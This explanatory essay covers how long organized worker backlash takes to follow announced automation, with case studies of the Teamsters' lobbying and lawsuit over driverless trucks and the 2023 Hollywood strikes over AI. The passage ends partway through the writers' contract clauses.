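# How Long Organized Backlash Takes to Follow Openly Announced Automation of Skilled Work

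## What the lag is measured from and to

Skilled workers sometimes organize against a machine that can do their work, or against the terms on which employers introduce it. This organized backlash includes petitions, lobbying, demands in contract talks, strikes, and occasionally breaking the machines. The lag is the time between the news of the machine and the backlash. It has lasted a few months in some trades and decades in others.

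Some of that difference is real, because truck drivers, Hollywood writers and actors, dockworkers, typesetters, the English textile workers called Luddites, and the workers facing artificial intelligence (AI) since 2022 have had different unions, laws and employers. But a fair amount, probably more than most comparisons allow for, comes from measuring the lag between different events. For example, writers may start counting at the inventor's demonstration or the first layoffs, and stop at the first petition or the signed contract.

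### Some labor vocabulary

Skilled work takes long training or practice to do well, so an employer cannot quickly replace a skilled worker with a newcomer. This gives skilled workers bargaining power. A machine that lets a beginner match their results threatens that power and the extra pay their training earns. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. A third of those in work valued their job mainly for its own sake, and a fifth would keep it even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. The offer was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that some workers would mind losing their craft even if their wages were replaced.

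Automation means having a machine or a program do tasks that people did before. It seldom removes a whole occupation at once. Sometimes the job remains but requires less skill, which economists call deskilling. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, give the example of the change from sail to steam, when shipowners replaced able seamen with unskilled hands but also began to need engineers. So workers can have good reason to fight a machine even where the total number of jobs does not fall.

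A trade union bargains with employers on behalf of its members, and this usually produces a collective agreement. *Collective Bargaining* (2015), a guide for governments from the UN's International Labour Organization, defines a collective agreement as a written agreement on working conditions and terms of employment between one or more employers and one or more workers' organizations. It binds both sides and everyone they signed for, and it overrides individual contracts except where the individual's terms are better. Collective agreements usually run for a fixed term, after which the two sides bargain again.

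Work rules are the parts of an agreement that govern how work is done. *Industry-wide work rules and productivity*, a study of Argentine union contracts, sorts them under headings such as safety, equipment, promotion and redeployment (moving workers between jobs). Bridgman (2015) calls work rules "restrictive" when they make an employer pay for unproductive hours. A rule requiring two operators at a machine that needs one would qualify. Employers tend to see such a rule as wasteful, while unions tend to see it as a way to share what the machine saves.

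In a strike, employees temporarily stop work to press a demand or a grievance, while in a lockout the employer shuts them out. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts both as "work stoppages" and publishes data only on those that involve at least 1,000 workers for at least one full shift. It generally leaves out protests and deliberate slowdowns.

### Where the clock can start

The lag could be measured from any of three points. Announcement is the date when a plan or ability to automate a kind of work becomes widely known among the workers concerned. First use is the date when the machine first does the work commercially. Wide adoption is the point when machines do a large share of the work and people are losing jobs because of it.

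Years can separate announcement from wide adoption, and workers' lives change in the meantime. Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Obsolescence Rents*, built a model of this. A young worker chooses an occupation expecting to spend two periods in it, youth and age. The worker enters if

w + δ·E[w′] > (1 + δ)·ϑ

where w is the wage today, E[w′] the wage the worker expects later, δ a discount on the future, and ϑ how much the worker dislikes the job in each period. At first nobody foresees the machine, and the later wage looks like the present one. Then comes a stage that Cavounidis and colleagues call "anticipatory dread". Workers now believe that in each period there is a chance λ that demand for their work will collapse, so the expected wage becomes a weighted average of a good outcome and a bad one:

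E[w′] = (1 − λ)·(wage without the collapse) + λ·(wage after it)

In these terms, announcement is the date on which λ rises above zero. Employers' demand for the work does not change that day, but fewer young people enter, so the remaining workers become scarcer and their pay rises. Wages crash only when the collapse arrives. The extra pay before then is the "obsolescence rent" of the title.

Cavounidis and colleagues checked the model against teamsters, the drivers of horse-drawn wagons. By about 1910 one could predict that motor trucks would displace them, but this did not happen until after the First World War, and their wages rose in the meantime. A lag measured from when pay began to fall would therefore start most of a decade late. Rising pay may also slow a backlash, since it is hard to recruit people to a fight while their wages are going up, but the evidence here concerns wages, employment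 and age, not protest.

Wide adoption is the hardest of the three dates to determine, partly because old techniques stay in use alongside new ones. Schneider and Vipond point out that sailing ships stayed in use long into the age of steam, and that water power drove much of American manufacturing until the end of the nineteenth century. Employment totals can also mislead. They report that mechanization cost the British bootmaking industry about 150,000 jobs and created about 142,000, but the old bootmakers did not move into the new jobs. Total employment in the industry would show only a small drop, even though a whole trade had disappeared.

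### Where the clock can stop

The first organized response is the earliest collective act of any kind, such as a petition, a bargaining demand or a lobbying campaign. The first mass action is the first large strike, riot or march about the automation. A binding settlement is a contract or law that deals with the automation.

Calling an event "large" requires a size threshold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics threshold of 1,000 workers is convenient for modern strikes, but it would not suit a riot in a small town two centuries ago. A settlement can be dated to the tentative agreement, when the Bureau ends a stoppage, or to the members' ratification vote, which may come later. Similarly, a law can be dated to its signing or to when it takes effect. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a California law on AI and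 layoffs in September 2026 that takes effect in July 2027. That nine-month difference matters much more for a lag of one year than for a lag of thirty.

Three lags follow, all counted from announcement:

- First-response lag: the time from announcement to the first organized response of any kind.
- Mass-action lag: the time from announcement to the first large strike, riot or march about the automation.
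- Settlement lag: the time from announcement to a binding contract or law that deals with the automation.

Announcement is the best starting point because it is the earliest date on which the workers could have acted. But inventors announce many machines that arrive late or never work, and counting from those announcements makes the lag look too long. Requiring that the news reach the workers concerned helps a little, since it excludes patents that nobody in the trade reads.

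### An invented trade

Suppose a country has 6,000 lens grinders, most of them in one union. In March 2000, the largest lens maker tells the trade press that it is building a machine to do their work. In March 2001, the union petitions the legislature, without success, to require a qualified grinder at every machine. The first machine goes into production in March 2004. By March 2008, machines grind half the country's lenses and a third of the grinders have lost their jobs. Three thousand grinders strike in March 2009 and return to work after six weeks without winning any terms on the machines. In March 2010, the next contract guarantees work to every grinder still employed.

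| Clock starts at | Stops at first organized response (2001) | Stops at first mass action (2009) | Stops at binding settlement (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement (2000) | 1 year | 9 years | 10 years |
| First use (2004) | −3 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| Wide adoption with job losses (2008) | −7 years | 1 year | 2 years |

The top row holds the three lags. The same history gives a lag of one year or ten, and the lower rows include negative lags because the union petitioned before any machine was running. A lag of one year also appears twice, once from announcement to petition and once from the layoffs to the strike, so two historians could report the same figure for events eight years apart.

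Different readers need different lags. A legislator who wants to know when letters will start arriving needs the first-response lag. A lens maker worried about a shutdown needs the mass-action lag, and a grinder with a mortgage needs the settlement lag. An observer of the trade in 2007 would have seen no strike and could have concluded only that the mass-action lag was longer than seven years.

### Why it matters that the announcement is open

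Workers can respond to a forecast or a company plan before anyone loses a job. *End of the Road?* (Salman, 2025) shows individual workers doing so. Salman measured how many Facebook friendships linked each New York zip code to places where companies were running driverless taxis. Where those ties were one standard deviation stronger, the share of commercial driver's licenses fell by 0.23 percentage points, about 9% of its average level. Among younger drivers, it fell by 0.41 points. Ties to cities without large-scale testing had no statistically significant effect, which makes it more likely that news of the technology was the cause. These declines came before driverless trucks were in wide use. But individual decisions to let a license lapse or never apply for one are not organized backlash, and if anything they shrink the group that might have started one.

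Canadian law gives the lag an exact start date for some employers by requiring them to announce technological change in writing. Under the Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985), an employer with a collective agreement must give the union at least 120 days' written notice of a technological change that is likely to affect a significant number of the workers it covers. The notice must describe the change, its date, the number and type of workers likely to be affected, and the effect on their terms or job security. The union then has 30 days to ask the labor board for leave to reopen bargaining. If it asks, the employer cannot make the change until the board refuses, or until the two sides settle or exhaust the Code's steps for a bargaining dispute. Employers whose agreements already contain a procedure for such changes are exempt.

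Opponents have no announcement of automation to respond to when an employer adopts it quietly, for example by not replacing people who retire, giving the remaining staff software that halves the work, or describing a layoff as restructuring. Much of it may stay out of sight, judging by US figures from 2025 and 2026. Employers cited AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, Giella reports from the count kept by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. But in New York, the notice that employers file before a mass layoff has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" since March 2025. After about a year, more than 160 companies had filed, and according to the National Law Review none had blamed the technology.

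The two counts do not strictly contradict each other, because they cover different places and months, and one counts jobs while the other counts companies. AI may also have had little to do with the New York layoffs. Still, zero out of 160 looks low, and a likely explanation is that employers are more willing to cite AI to investors than on a government form.

California's new law will require employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, but it keeps the existing 60-day notice period, according to the law firm Littler's summary, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The disclosures will date the job losses but, unlike the Canadian notice, will not give advance warning of the technology itself.

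Older cases often lack an announcement date because an inventor tried a machine in a workshop and word spread without anyone recording when. Researchers then have to measure the lag from the machine's first use or from a legal change, such as the repeal of a statute that had kept the machine out. If workers knew about the machine before it ran, counting from first use makes their response look quicker than it was, so a short lag is less reliable in an old case than in a modern one.

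### What does not count as backlash

Worry about automation does not count as organized backlash. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found that most respondents in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. People who expect automation to hurt others rather than themselves may be less likely to join a backlash.

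People seem more likely to respond to the threat of automation when it is personal. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 US workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years, and the average answer was 35%. They then showed a randomly chosen half the average estimate for their own occupation. Workers who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought became more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, instead gave Americans a general story about automation and found no increase in support for government intervention. Her respondents mostly thought firms were justified in automating. The results may differ because a general story doesn't tell people the risk to their own jobs.

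Even so, Golin and Rauh measured what people said they would do, which can be very different from what they actually do. *It's Always a Losing Game (2024)* looked at how workers deal with workplace surveillance, a different grievance but a similar problem. Workers on Reddit regularly urged each other to turn to unions and strikes, but few of those the researchers heard from had done so.

Whether the backlash succeeds is also a separate question from how long it takes. Schneider and Vipond argue that resistance to a machine often aims to shape how employers use it, not simply to keep it out, so the machine's arrival does not prove that the backlash failed or never happened. A strike that the workers lose still has a mass-action lag, though it may never have a settlement lag. A settlement does not have to be a victory for the workers either. A contract that lets the employer install any machine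 it wants, in return for guarantees to the current workforce, ends the settlement lag just as a law forbidding the machine would.

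## Lobbying against a forecast: driverless trucks

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, a union that represents American truck drivers and has about 1.3 million members in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico, was lobbying Congress against driverless trucks by the summer of 2017. No company ran a regular freight service on public highways with nobody at the wheel until 2025, so the first-response lag ended almost eight years before first use.

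### Demonstrations and forecasts

In May 2015, the truck maker Freightliner demonstrated a truck in Nevada that could steer itself on the highway, and pitched it as a help to the driver, who would stay in the seat. A demonstration in October 2016 looked much more like replacement. Otto, a startup that Uber had recently bought, sent a load of beer about 120 miles down a Colorado interstate while the driver sat in the sleeping compartment behind the seats.

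In December 2016 the White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million US jobs, including those of 1.3 to 1.7 million heavy truck drivers. White House economists made this crude estimate by multiplying the number of people in each driving occupation by a guess at the share machines could replace, which was 80% to 100% for heavy trucks. They gave no date for the losses. In May 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, projected that driverless trucks could cut demand for drivers in the United States and Europe by 50% to 70% by 2030 if companies adopted them quickly.

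### The 2017 campaign in Congress

In June 2017, House lawmakers held a hearing on 14 draft bills about self-driving vehicles. *Teamsters union tackles self-driving trucks issue* (Robotics & Automation News, 2017) reported that the Teamsters were "closely monitoring" the technology and asking that any federal law take account of safety and of the millions of people who work in transportation. On July 27, the House Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously approved a bill that covered only vehicles under 10,000 pounds. The union praised the exclusion of heavier trucks the next day. Shepardson (2017), in *Union cheers as trucks kept out of U.S. self-driving legislation*, reported that it had been lobbying at both federal and state level to slow legislation that would help companies roll out self-driving trucks.

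The full House passed the bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, on September 6. James P. Hoffa, then the Teamsters' president, said in Teamsters' *Hoffa* (2017) that the union was encouraged by the bipartisan agreement to exempt commercial vehicles. According to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, the House definition of a self-driving car "does not include a commercial motor vehicle", and the Senate version had the same effect because of its 10,000-pound weight limit (a loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds).

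The bill raised from 2,500 to 100,000 the number of cars a year that each carmaker could put on the road without meeting safety standards written with human drivers in mind. It also barred states from regulating the design or performance of automated vehicles. Neither change applied to trucks. The exemption did not ban driverless trucks, but the old federal standards still applied to them and any state could still restrict them.

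The forecasts gave the Teamsters a reason to act, but the union had nothing specific to oppose until the bills were drafted. A large union has staff in Washington who read draft bills as part of their job, so the Teamsters could notice the bills before any driver was laid off or complained. The union won easily because it only had to persuade the sponsors that trucks were not worth a fight and that a definition should be narrowed. A ban on driverless trucks would have needed a majority in Congress for a new law. The sponsors wanted votes from both parties, and Safe Home Alabama's *House Passes Major Piece of Driverless Vehicle Legislation* connects the omission of trucks to that aim.

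The sponsors also gave up very little by agreeing to leave trucks out. In 2017 nobody was selling driverless trucks, so no shipper relied on them and no factory town built them. The carmakers, who had the most money at stake, got what they wanted whether or not trucks were included. The American Trucking Associations, which lobbies for trucking companies, did ask senators to include trucks, but those companies could not yet buy driverless ones.

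The House committee might have left trucks out of the bill even without the Teamsters' lobbying. *Autonomous Commercial Vehicles Closer to Hitting the Road After New Developments* (2017), by the law firm Holland & Knight, points out that the committee had no authority over the federal agency that regulates trucking. Including trucks would have started a dispute with another committee, which might have slowed or killed the bill.

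Committee jurisdiction probably explains part of why the House bill left out trucks, but it does not explain the Senate bill well. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees both cars and trucks, and its chairman, John Thune, was sympathetic to including trucks. In September the union sent an official to testify against including them (Teamsters, 2017), and the committee's bill left them out despite Thune's sympathy. A lobbying report in the U.S. Senate records lists "exemption of commercial motor vehicles" in both bills among the issues that Frederick McLuckie, a Teamsters lobbyist, worked on. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking relayed reports that the House had dropped trucks as a concession to unions.

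The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, a group for truckers who own their trucks and whom the Teamsters do not represent, also opposed including driverless trucks in the legislation, according to Holland & Knight. The Teamsters argued about safety as much as jobs. In an interview reproduced in Safe Home Alabama's *Teamsters Chief Fears U.S. Self-Driving Trucks May be Unsafe, Hit Jobs*, Hoffa named highway safety first and jobs second. The safety argument can also appeal to motorists who have no interest in truckers' wages but dislike the idea of sharing a road with a driverless truck.

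Neither bill became law, so the exemption the union had won never took effect. The Senate version did not reach a floor vote and expired at the end of 2018.

### The lag

The length of the lag depends on which demonstration counts as the announcement. The table uses the Freightliner truck of May 2015 and the Otto beer run of October 2016.

| Event | Date | Since Freightliner | Since Otto |
|---|---|---|---|
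| Teamsters press Congress on self-driving bills | June 2017 | 2 years 1 month | 8 months |
| House committee approves a bill without trucks | July 2017 | 2 years 2 months | 9 months |
| California governor vetoes first human-operator bill | September 2023 | 8 years 4 months | 6 years 11 months |
| Aurora starts driverless freight in Texas | April 2025 | 9 years 11 months | 8 years 6 months |
| California lifts its ban on heavy driverless trucks | April 2026 | 10 years 11 months | 9 years 6 months |
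| Teamsters sue over California's new rules | August 2026 | 11 years 3 months | 9 years 10 months |

Otto is a better starting point than Freightliner, which was still promising drivers a job behind the wheel. Counting from Otto, the first response came after about eight months and the first driverless freight after eight and a half years. Alert truckers could arguably have seen what was coming in October 2010, when Google revealed its self-driving car. Counting from then, the response took six years and eight months and driverless freight took fourteen and a half years, so the response still came first.

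The delay may have been shorter than eight months. The Detroit Bureau reported in the summer of 2017 that the Teamsters had lobbied against state bills on platooning, in which electronically linked trucks follow one another closely to save fuel. Some of that lobbying may have taken place before June.

The date of first use is also a little uncertain. TuSimple, a startup, sent a truck 80 miles through Arizona with nobody on board in December 2021, but this was a test. Kodiak, another developer, had driverless trucks hauling sand for a customer in the Texas oil fields a few months before Aurora started, but on private roads. The lobbying began years before either.

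Driverless trucks have not yet led to a large strike or march, more than ten years after the first demonstration of the technology, though several hundred Teamsters rallied in Sacramento in 2023.

### How many jobs were really at stake

In *Truck-Driving Jobs: Are They Headed for Rapid Elimination?* (2020), the economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco used federal occupation statistics and data on drivers' daily tasks to examine the forecasts that opened the campaign, and found that they overstated the number of jobs at risk. The popular figure of about three million truckers combined heavy-truck drivers with people who drive delivery vans or sell goods along a route. Besides driving, heavy-truck drivers inspect the vehicle, secure the cargo, handle paperwork and deal with customers, which driving software does not do. The technology under development was also much better suited to long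 highway trips than to city streets. Counting only the long-haul jobs left about 300,000 to 400,000 at risk.

Steve Viscelli, a sociologist and former long-haul truck driver, reached a similar figure by a different method. For *Driverless?* (2018), he interviewed engineers, executives, drivers and union officials to work out how companies were likely to use the trucks. In his most likely scenario, trucks would drive themselves between yards near highway exits, and people would drive the local streets at each end. He concluded that about 294,000 long-distance jobs were at risk. He also expected many new local driving jobs, perhaps more than the number lost, but with lower pay and worse conditions unless governments stepped in.

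Viscelli's breakdown helps explain the Teamsters' behavior, because a forecast that was far too high for the occupation was much less wrong for the union's own members. About 211,000 of the jobs he considered exposed were in ordinary full-truckload hauling, where pay is poor, turnover is high and unions are rare. The other 83,000 were long-distance jobs with parcel companies and with carriers that combine small shipments. These were among the best jobs in trucking, and Teamsters drivers were concentrated in them.

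Both studies came out after the 2017 campaign and probably wouldn't have changed it. A union has good reason to lobby over a few words in a bill to protect 83,000 well-paid jobs, and probably far fewer. The union has not adopted the lower numbers since. In 2026, its California branch warned that the state's new rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). Gittleman and Monaco's highest estimate for the whole country was about the same.

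The 2030 forecast now looks far from being met. Aurora planned to have more than 200 self-driving trucks by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*. Even if each did the work of three drivers, that would be 600 jobs, or 0.2% of Viscelli's total.

### California: from a rule to a bill to a lawsuit

The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed driverless testing from April 2018, but its rules excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds. This suited the Teamsters, but the DMV could change its own rules, so the union backed a bill that would have required by statute a trained human operator on board every self-driving vehicle over that weight.

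The legislature passed the bill in 2023 and a similar one in 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed both. His main reason in 2023 was that the DMV already had all the authority it needed. Meanwhile, on August 30, 2024, about a month before the second veto, the DMV published draft rules covering both commercial and passenger vehicles. After two rounds of revisions, it adopted the final version on April 28, 2026, which opened the state's roads to heavy driverless trucks.

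This request was harder to grant than the one in 2017. The union now needed a governor's signature on a new requirement, and Aurora and Kodiak, which wanted to operate in the state, had something to lose. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

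Under the new rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a heavy truck developer must log 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one before it can apply to operate commercially. Only 100,000 miles in each phase have to be driven in California, according to the California Assembly paper. Twenty trucks each covering 100,000 miles a year would finish both phases in six months.

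The Teamsters promised within days to fight the rules, as Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026) reported. They sued in August. Teamsters (2026) accuse the DMV of avoiding a full economic study by using a shortcut meant for rules with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in their first year. They say the DMV's own analysis found no jobs that the trucks would eliminate.

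Benefits as well as costs count toward the $50 million threshold. To get the rules struck down, the union therefore told the court that self-driving truck companies would invest hundreds of millions of dollars in California, in buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians, according to Missoula Current. This was an odd argument for the union to make, because the investment was its opponents' best selling point.

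Despite the suit, the DMV issued the first permits to Aurora and Kodiak days later (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The union also tried to influence the next administration, and Xavier Becerra, then a candidate for governor, promised that month to reverse the heavy-truck rules if elected. Politicians had some reason to listen, since 85% of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks in a 2026 survey by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which the California Assembly paper cites. But 61% also said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless vehicles. Much of this opposition is therefore to unregulated vehicles and could fade if the safety rules look strict, leaving the Teamsters with fewer allies in their argument about jobs.

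### Bargaining over the terms in Washington

The union's federal position has changed along with the technology. In 2017 it wanted trucks out of the bill. In September 2023 it called on Congress to act, but not to consider any package on self-driving vehicles that did not directly address the effects on workers (Teamsters, 2023). In May 2026 it praised a House committee for including a framework for automated vehicles, including trucks, in a transportation bill, the BUILD America 250 Act (Teamsters, 2026).

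The bill's terms, set out in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), explain much of the warmth. Developers would have to show that a truck drives at least as safely as a person, under a standard that the Transportation Department would write within two years. Anyone who drives or monitors a truck remotely would need the proper license and would have to be in the United States, and monitoring would count as driving time under the limits on drivers' hours. Unions would have seats on the committee that recommends further rules, and a grant program would support drivers and mechanics. But the bill would require a human on board only in a few cases, mainly loads of hazardous materials, vehicles carrying mostly children, and systems that still rely on a person to take over.

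The Teamsters praised the bill as something "for state and local governments to build upon", but the lawyers, Peters and colleagues, read it as confirming that federal law overrides state truck safety laws for automated trucks too. If they are right, the national union has endorsed a bill that could undo the human-operator law its California branch has spent years asking for. The union may think the other terms are worth that risk, or it may think the courts will leave states more room than the lawyers expect.

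None of this is law yet. The committee approved the bill 62 to 2 on May 22, 2026, but the full House never voted on it (Davis, 2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*). Democrats take control of the House in January. Rick Larsen, who will probably lead the committee, has said he won't start from scratch, although transit and road-safety groups want him to (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). A stopgap law keeps existing transportation programs going until December 11, 2026 (AASHTO Journal, *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov’t Funding*). Meanwhile, the Transportation Department is updating its regulations (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*), and as of August, states were writing theirs while companies expanded (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write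 rules*).

### Did the lobbying delay the trucks?

The union may have caused the eight-year delay between the lobbying and the first driverless freight. The best evidence is California, where the ban on heavy driverless vehicles suited the union and, as Missoula Current reports, led companies to develop their trucks elsewhere.

Texas is the best evidence against the idea that union lobbying delayed driverless trucks. In 2017, the year of the Teamsters' campaign in Congress, Texas passed a law allowing vehicles to operate on its roads with no driver, without a weight limit like California's. Developers tested there for years with people in the seat, but none was ready to remove the driver from a commercial highway run until Aurora did so between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the company that made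 the truck. Union lobbying can't explain the seven-and-a-half-year wait in Texas, because the union had lost there.

Uber closed its truck program in 2018, and Starsky Robotics shut down in 2020. In 2023 Embark folded, Waymo shelved its trucks and TuSimple decided to leave the US market. Technical trouble and a shortage of investors' money explain these closures and withdrawals better than the wording of a bill that never passed.

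Congress did nothing for driverless cars either, yet by 2020 Waymo was carrying paying passengers around Phoenix without a driver, more than four years before Aurora's first driverless truck run. The extra delay for trucks more likely came from the difficulty of the job than from Congress's inaction. A loaded truck at highway speed needs much more distance to stop than a taxi on a city street, so its sensors have to detect hazards from much farther away.

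One federal rule did hinder driverless trucks, but the union's exemption had little to do with it. The rule requires drivers of a disabled truck to set out warning markers around it, which is hard to do with nobody on board. This was an obstacle but not the de facto ban that Reason (2026) calls it, since Aurora started its Texas service while the rule was in force. The rule comes from the federal trucking agency, over which the House committee had no authority in 2017, so including trucks in that year's House bill would have left it in place.

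There may still have been an indirect effect. Losing California, with its huge ports and warehouses, made driverless trucks less valuable to investors, and some companies might have lasted longer if they had expected to operate there. This effect is hard to measure, and nobody seems to have tried.

Even in California, the union's influence is uncertain. The state's first testing rules appear to have already excluded heavy vehicles in 2014, before the Freightliner and Otto demonstrations and three years before the campaign in Congress. So the Teamsters may have helped to keep a ban that cautious regulators wrote without them. If Aurora could have started in California when it started in Texas, and if it gets a commercial permit in California in 2027, the ban will have delayed it by about two years in one state. In the rest of the country, the union's lobbying probably delayed the industry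 very little.

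## How a contract deadline sets the date: the Hollywood strikes

The Teamsters started lobbying over driverless trucks when Congress drafted a bill, but a contract set the date of the Hollywood writers' strike. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, went on strike against the major studios on May 2, 2023, 153 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes essays, stories and dialogue on request. The guild could move that fast because its three-year contract ran out on May 1.

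### What an expiring contract allows

Most American union contracts bar strikes while they are in force. A union that learns of a new machine in the first year of a contract can lobby and complain, but it usually cannot strike until the contract ends, and the employer has little reason to concede anything before then. Canada's rule on reopening bargaining over technological change would not have helped the writers much, because it depends on a notice from the employer, and ChatGPT came from a company that did not employ them.

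Near the end of a contract, the union has to draw up demands and the employers have to answer them, whether or not a new technology has appeared, so adding a demand about automation takes very little extra work. The Writers Guild of America published 14 demands on February 27, 2023, and one of them was to regulate "material produced using artificial intelligence or similar technologies". White (2023), in *WGA Sets Its Pattern Of Demands For Looming Contract Talks*, found the list very similar to the one from 2020. The guild's constitution required a vote on the demands, and 98.4% of the 5,643 members who voted approved them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members nearly unanimous in approving bargaining demands* (2023).

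The wait therefore depends heavily on when in the contract the news arrives. If a machine appears at a random moment during a three-year contract, the average wait until expiry is 18 months. ChatGPT appeared with 152 days left, and only about a seventh of a three-year contract falls that close to the end.

| Event | Date | Days since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild lists AI among its demands | February 27, 2023 | 89 |
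| Writers strike | May 2, 2023 | 153 |
| Film and television actors strike | July 14, 2023 | 226 |
| Writers' new contract begins | September 25, 2023 | 299 |
| Actors reach a tentative deal | November 8, 2023 | 343 |
| Video game performers strike | July 26, 2024 | 604 |
| Video game performers ratify a contract | July 9, 2025 | 952 |

For the writers, the first-response lag was 89 days, the mass-action lag 153 days and the settlement lag 299 days. The actors followed the same pattern two months later. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, issued a statement on AI and digital doubles on March 17, 2023, and struck on July 14, two weeks after its contract was originally due to end.

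These are very short lags, but the figure of 153 days needs a caveat, because the writers had several reasons to strike besides AI.

### What the studios had announced

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made software's ability to write widely known, but no studio appears to have announced a plan to replace writers with software. Coyle (2023) reported in *Hollywood screenwriters’ deal hints at future labor battles* that the studios thought it was too early to deal with AI and preferred to wait until 2026.

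Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024) draws on interviews with several of the writers after the strike. Few thought the software of the time could write a good script. They feared that a studio would use it to produce a bad first draft and then hire one writer to fix the draft at the rate for a rewrite, which in film is just over a quarter of the minimum for an original screenplay. On a high-budget film, where the original minimum is a little over $160,000, the studio would save almost $120,000 a script, a small part of the film's budget. Television writers had more to lose, because a few days of rewriting could replace months of work for a whole room of writers.

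The studios did little to calm these fears. The guild had proposed that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that its output not count as source material, and that nobody use members' scripts to train it. According to the WGA's (2023) table of the two sides' positions on May 1, the studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about advances in technology. Their refusal didn't mean they planned to use AI in these ways, but it was the closest thing to an announcement that the writers got.

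The actors had more to go on than the writers, who were reasoning from what a chatbot could do. Studios were already using AI to make older actors look young, as with Harrison Ford in the latest "Indiana Jones" film (Fortune, 2023). In July, SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors, pay them for half a day, and then use their likenesses for any purpose forever without consent. The studios denied having proposed this, but whichever side was right, the accusation was about an employer's offer at the bargaining table.

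### Would they have struck without AI?

The writers almost certainly would have. Streaming had been cutting their incomes for years through shorter seasons, smaller writing staffs and lower residuals (the payments writers receive when a show is reused). Brookings reports that half of television writers were earning the union minimum in recent years, up from a third in the 2013–14 season.

The guild's own table from the eve of the strike supports this, listing AI last among 15 open items. The guild valued its proposals at about $429 million a year and the studios' offer at about $86 million. The studios refused to make a counteroffer on seven items, including the minimum size of a writing staff and a residual based on viewership, but AI was not one of them. When members authorized the strike in April, with nearly 98% of 9,218 votes, Fortune's *‘Our membership has spoken’* (2023) presented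 the dispute as one about pay.

AI mattered more once the strike was under way. Coyle describes it as a lesser demand that became "an existential rallying cry", partly because residual formulas make poor slogans. The issue probably helped win public sympathy, though that is hard to measure.

It is less clear whether AI made the strike longer. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, said in a statement in late August or early September that the two sides were close on AI and far apart on staffing. It listed a revised AI proposal from August 17, the day after the guild sent its own. But on September 8, WGA (2023) told members that the studios had made one proposal in 130 days and had not moved since. Both sides were trying to win over the same writers, so neither account is neutral. Coyle reports that the wording on AI was a sticking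 point in the final week, which suggests that AMPTP's claim to be close was optimistic.

The actors would probably have gone on strike even without the dispute over AI, though this is less certain than it is for the writers. They wanted an 11% raise in the first year, and the studios offered 5%. They also wanted a share of streaming revenue, which the studios refused outright. Those two disputes could easily have caused a strike on their own. But the threat from AI was more concrete for actors than for writers, and the actors' union treated AI as one of its main issues from the start, so the strike might have been shorter without it.

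The 153 days between ChatGPT's release and the writers' strike mostly reflect when the writers' contract expired. The strike was coming anyway, but ChatGPT led to the AI terms in the settlement.

### The writers' clauses

The AI rules in Article 72 of the 2023 contract (WGA, 2023) depend on the definition of "literary material", meaning stories, scripts and the like. Film and television contracts set pay and credit according to who wrote this material. Under Article 72, AI is not a person and so cannot be a writer, and nothing it produces is literary material.

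This wording determines what the writer is paid. If a studio has AI generate a screenplay that nobody has published or used before, and asks a writer to rework it, the studio must tell the writer that AI produced it. It must also pay at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the extra sum due when a writer starts with no assigned material, which eliminates the saving of almost $120,000. The AI draft does not count as source material when the guild decides the credit, and it cannot cost the writer "separated rights", the rights that the author of an original story keeps in later uses of it. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, the second gets the ordinary rewrite rate.

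Several other rules deal with who may use the software:

- A writer may use AI only with the company's consent and under its policies. The result then counts as the writer's own literary material.
- A company may not require a writer to use a program that writes, such as ChatGPT. It may require one that checks for plagiarism.
- Each company must meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how it uses AI and plans to use it.

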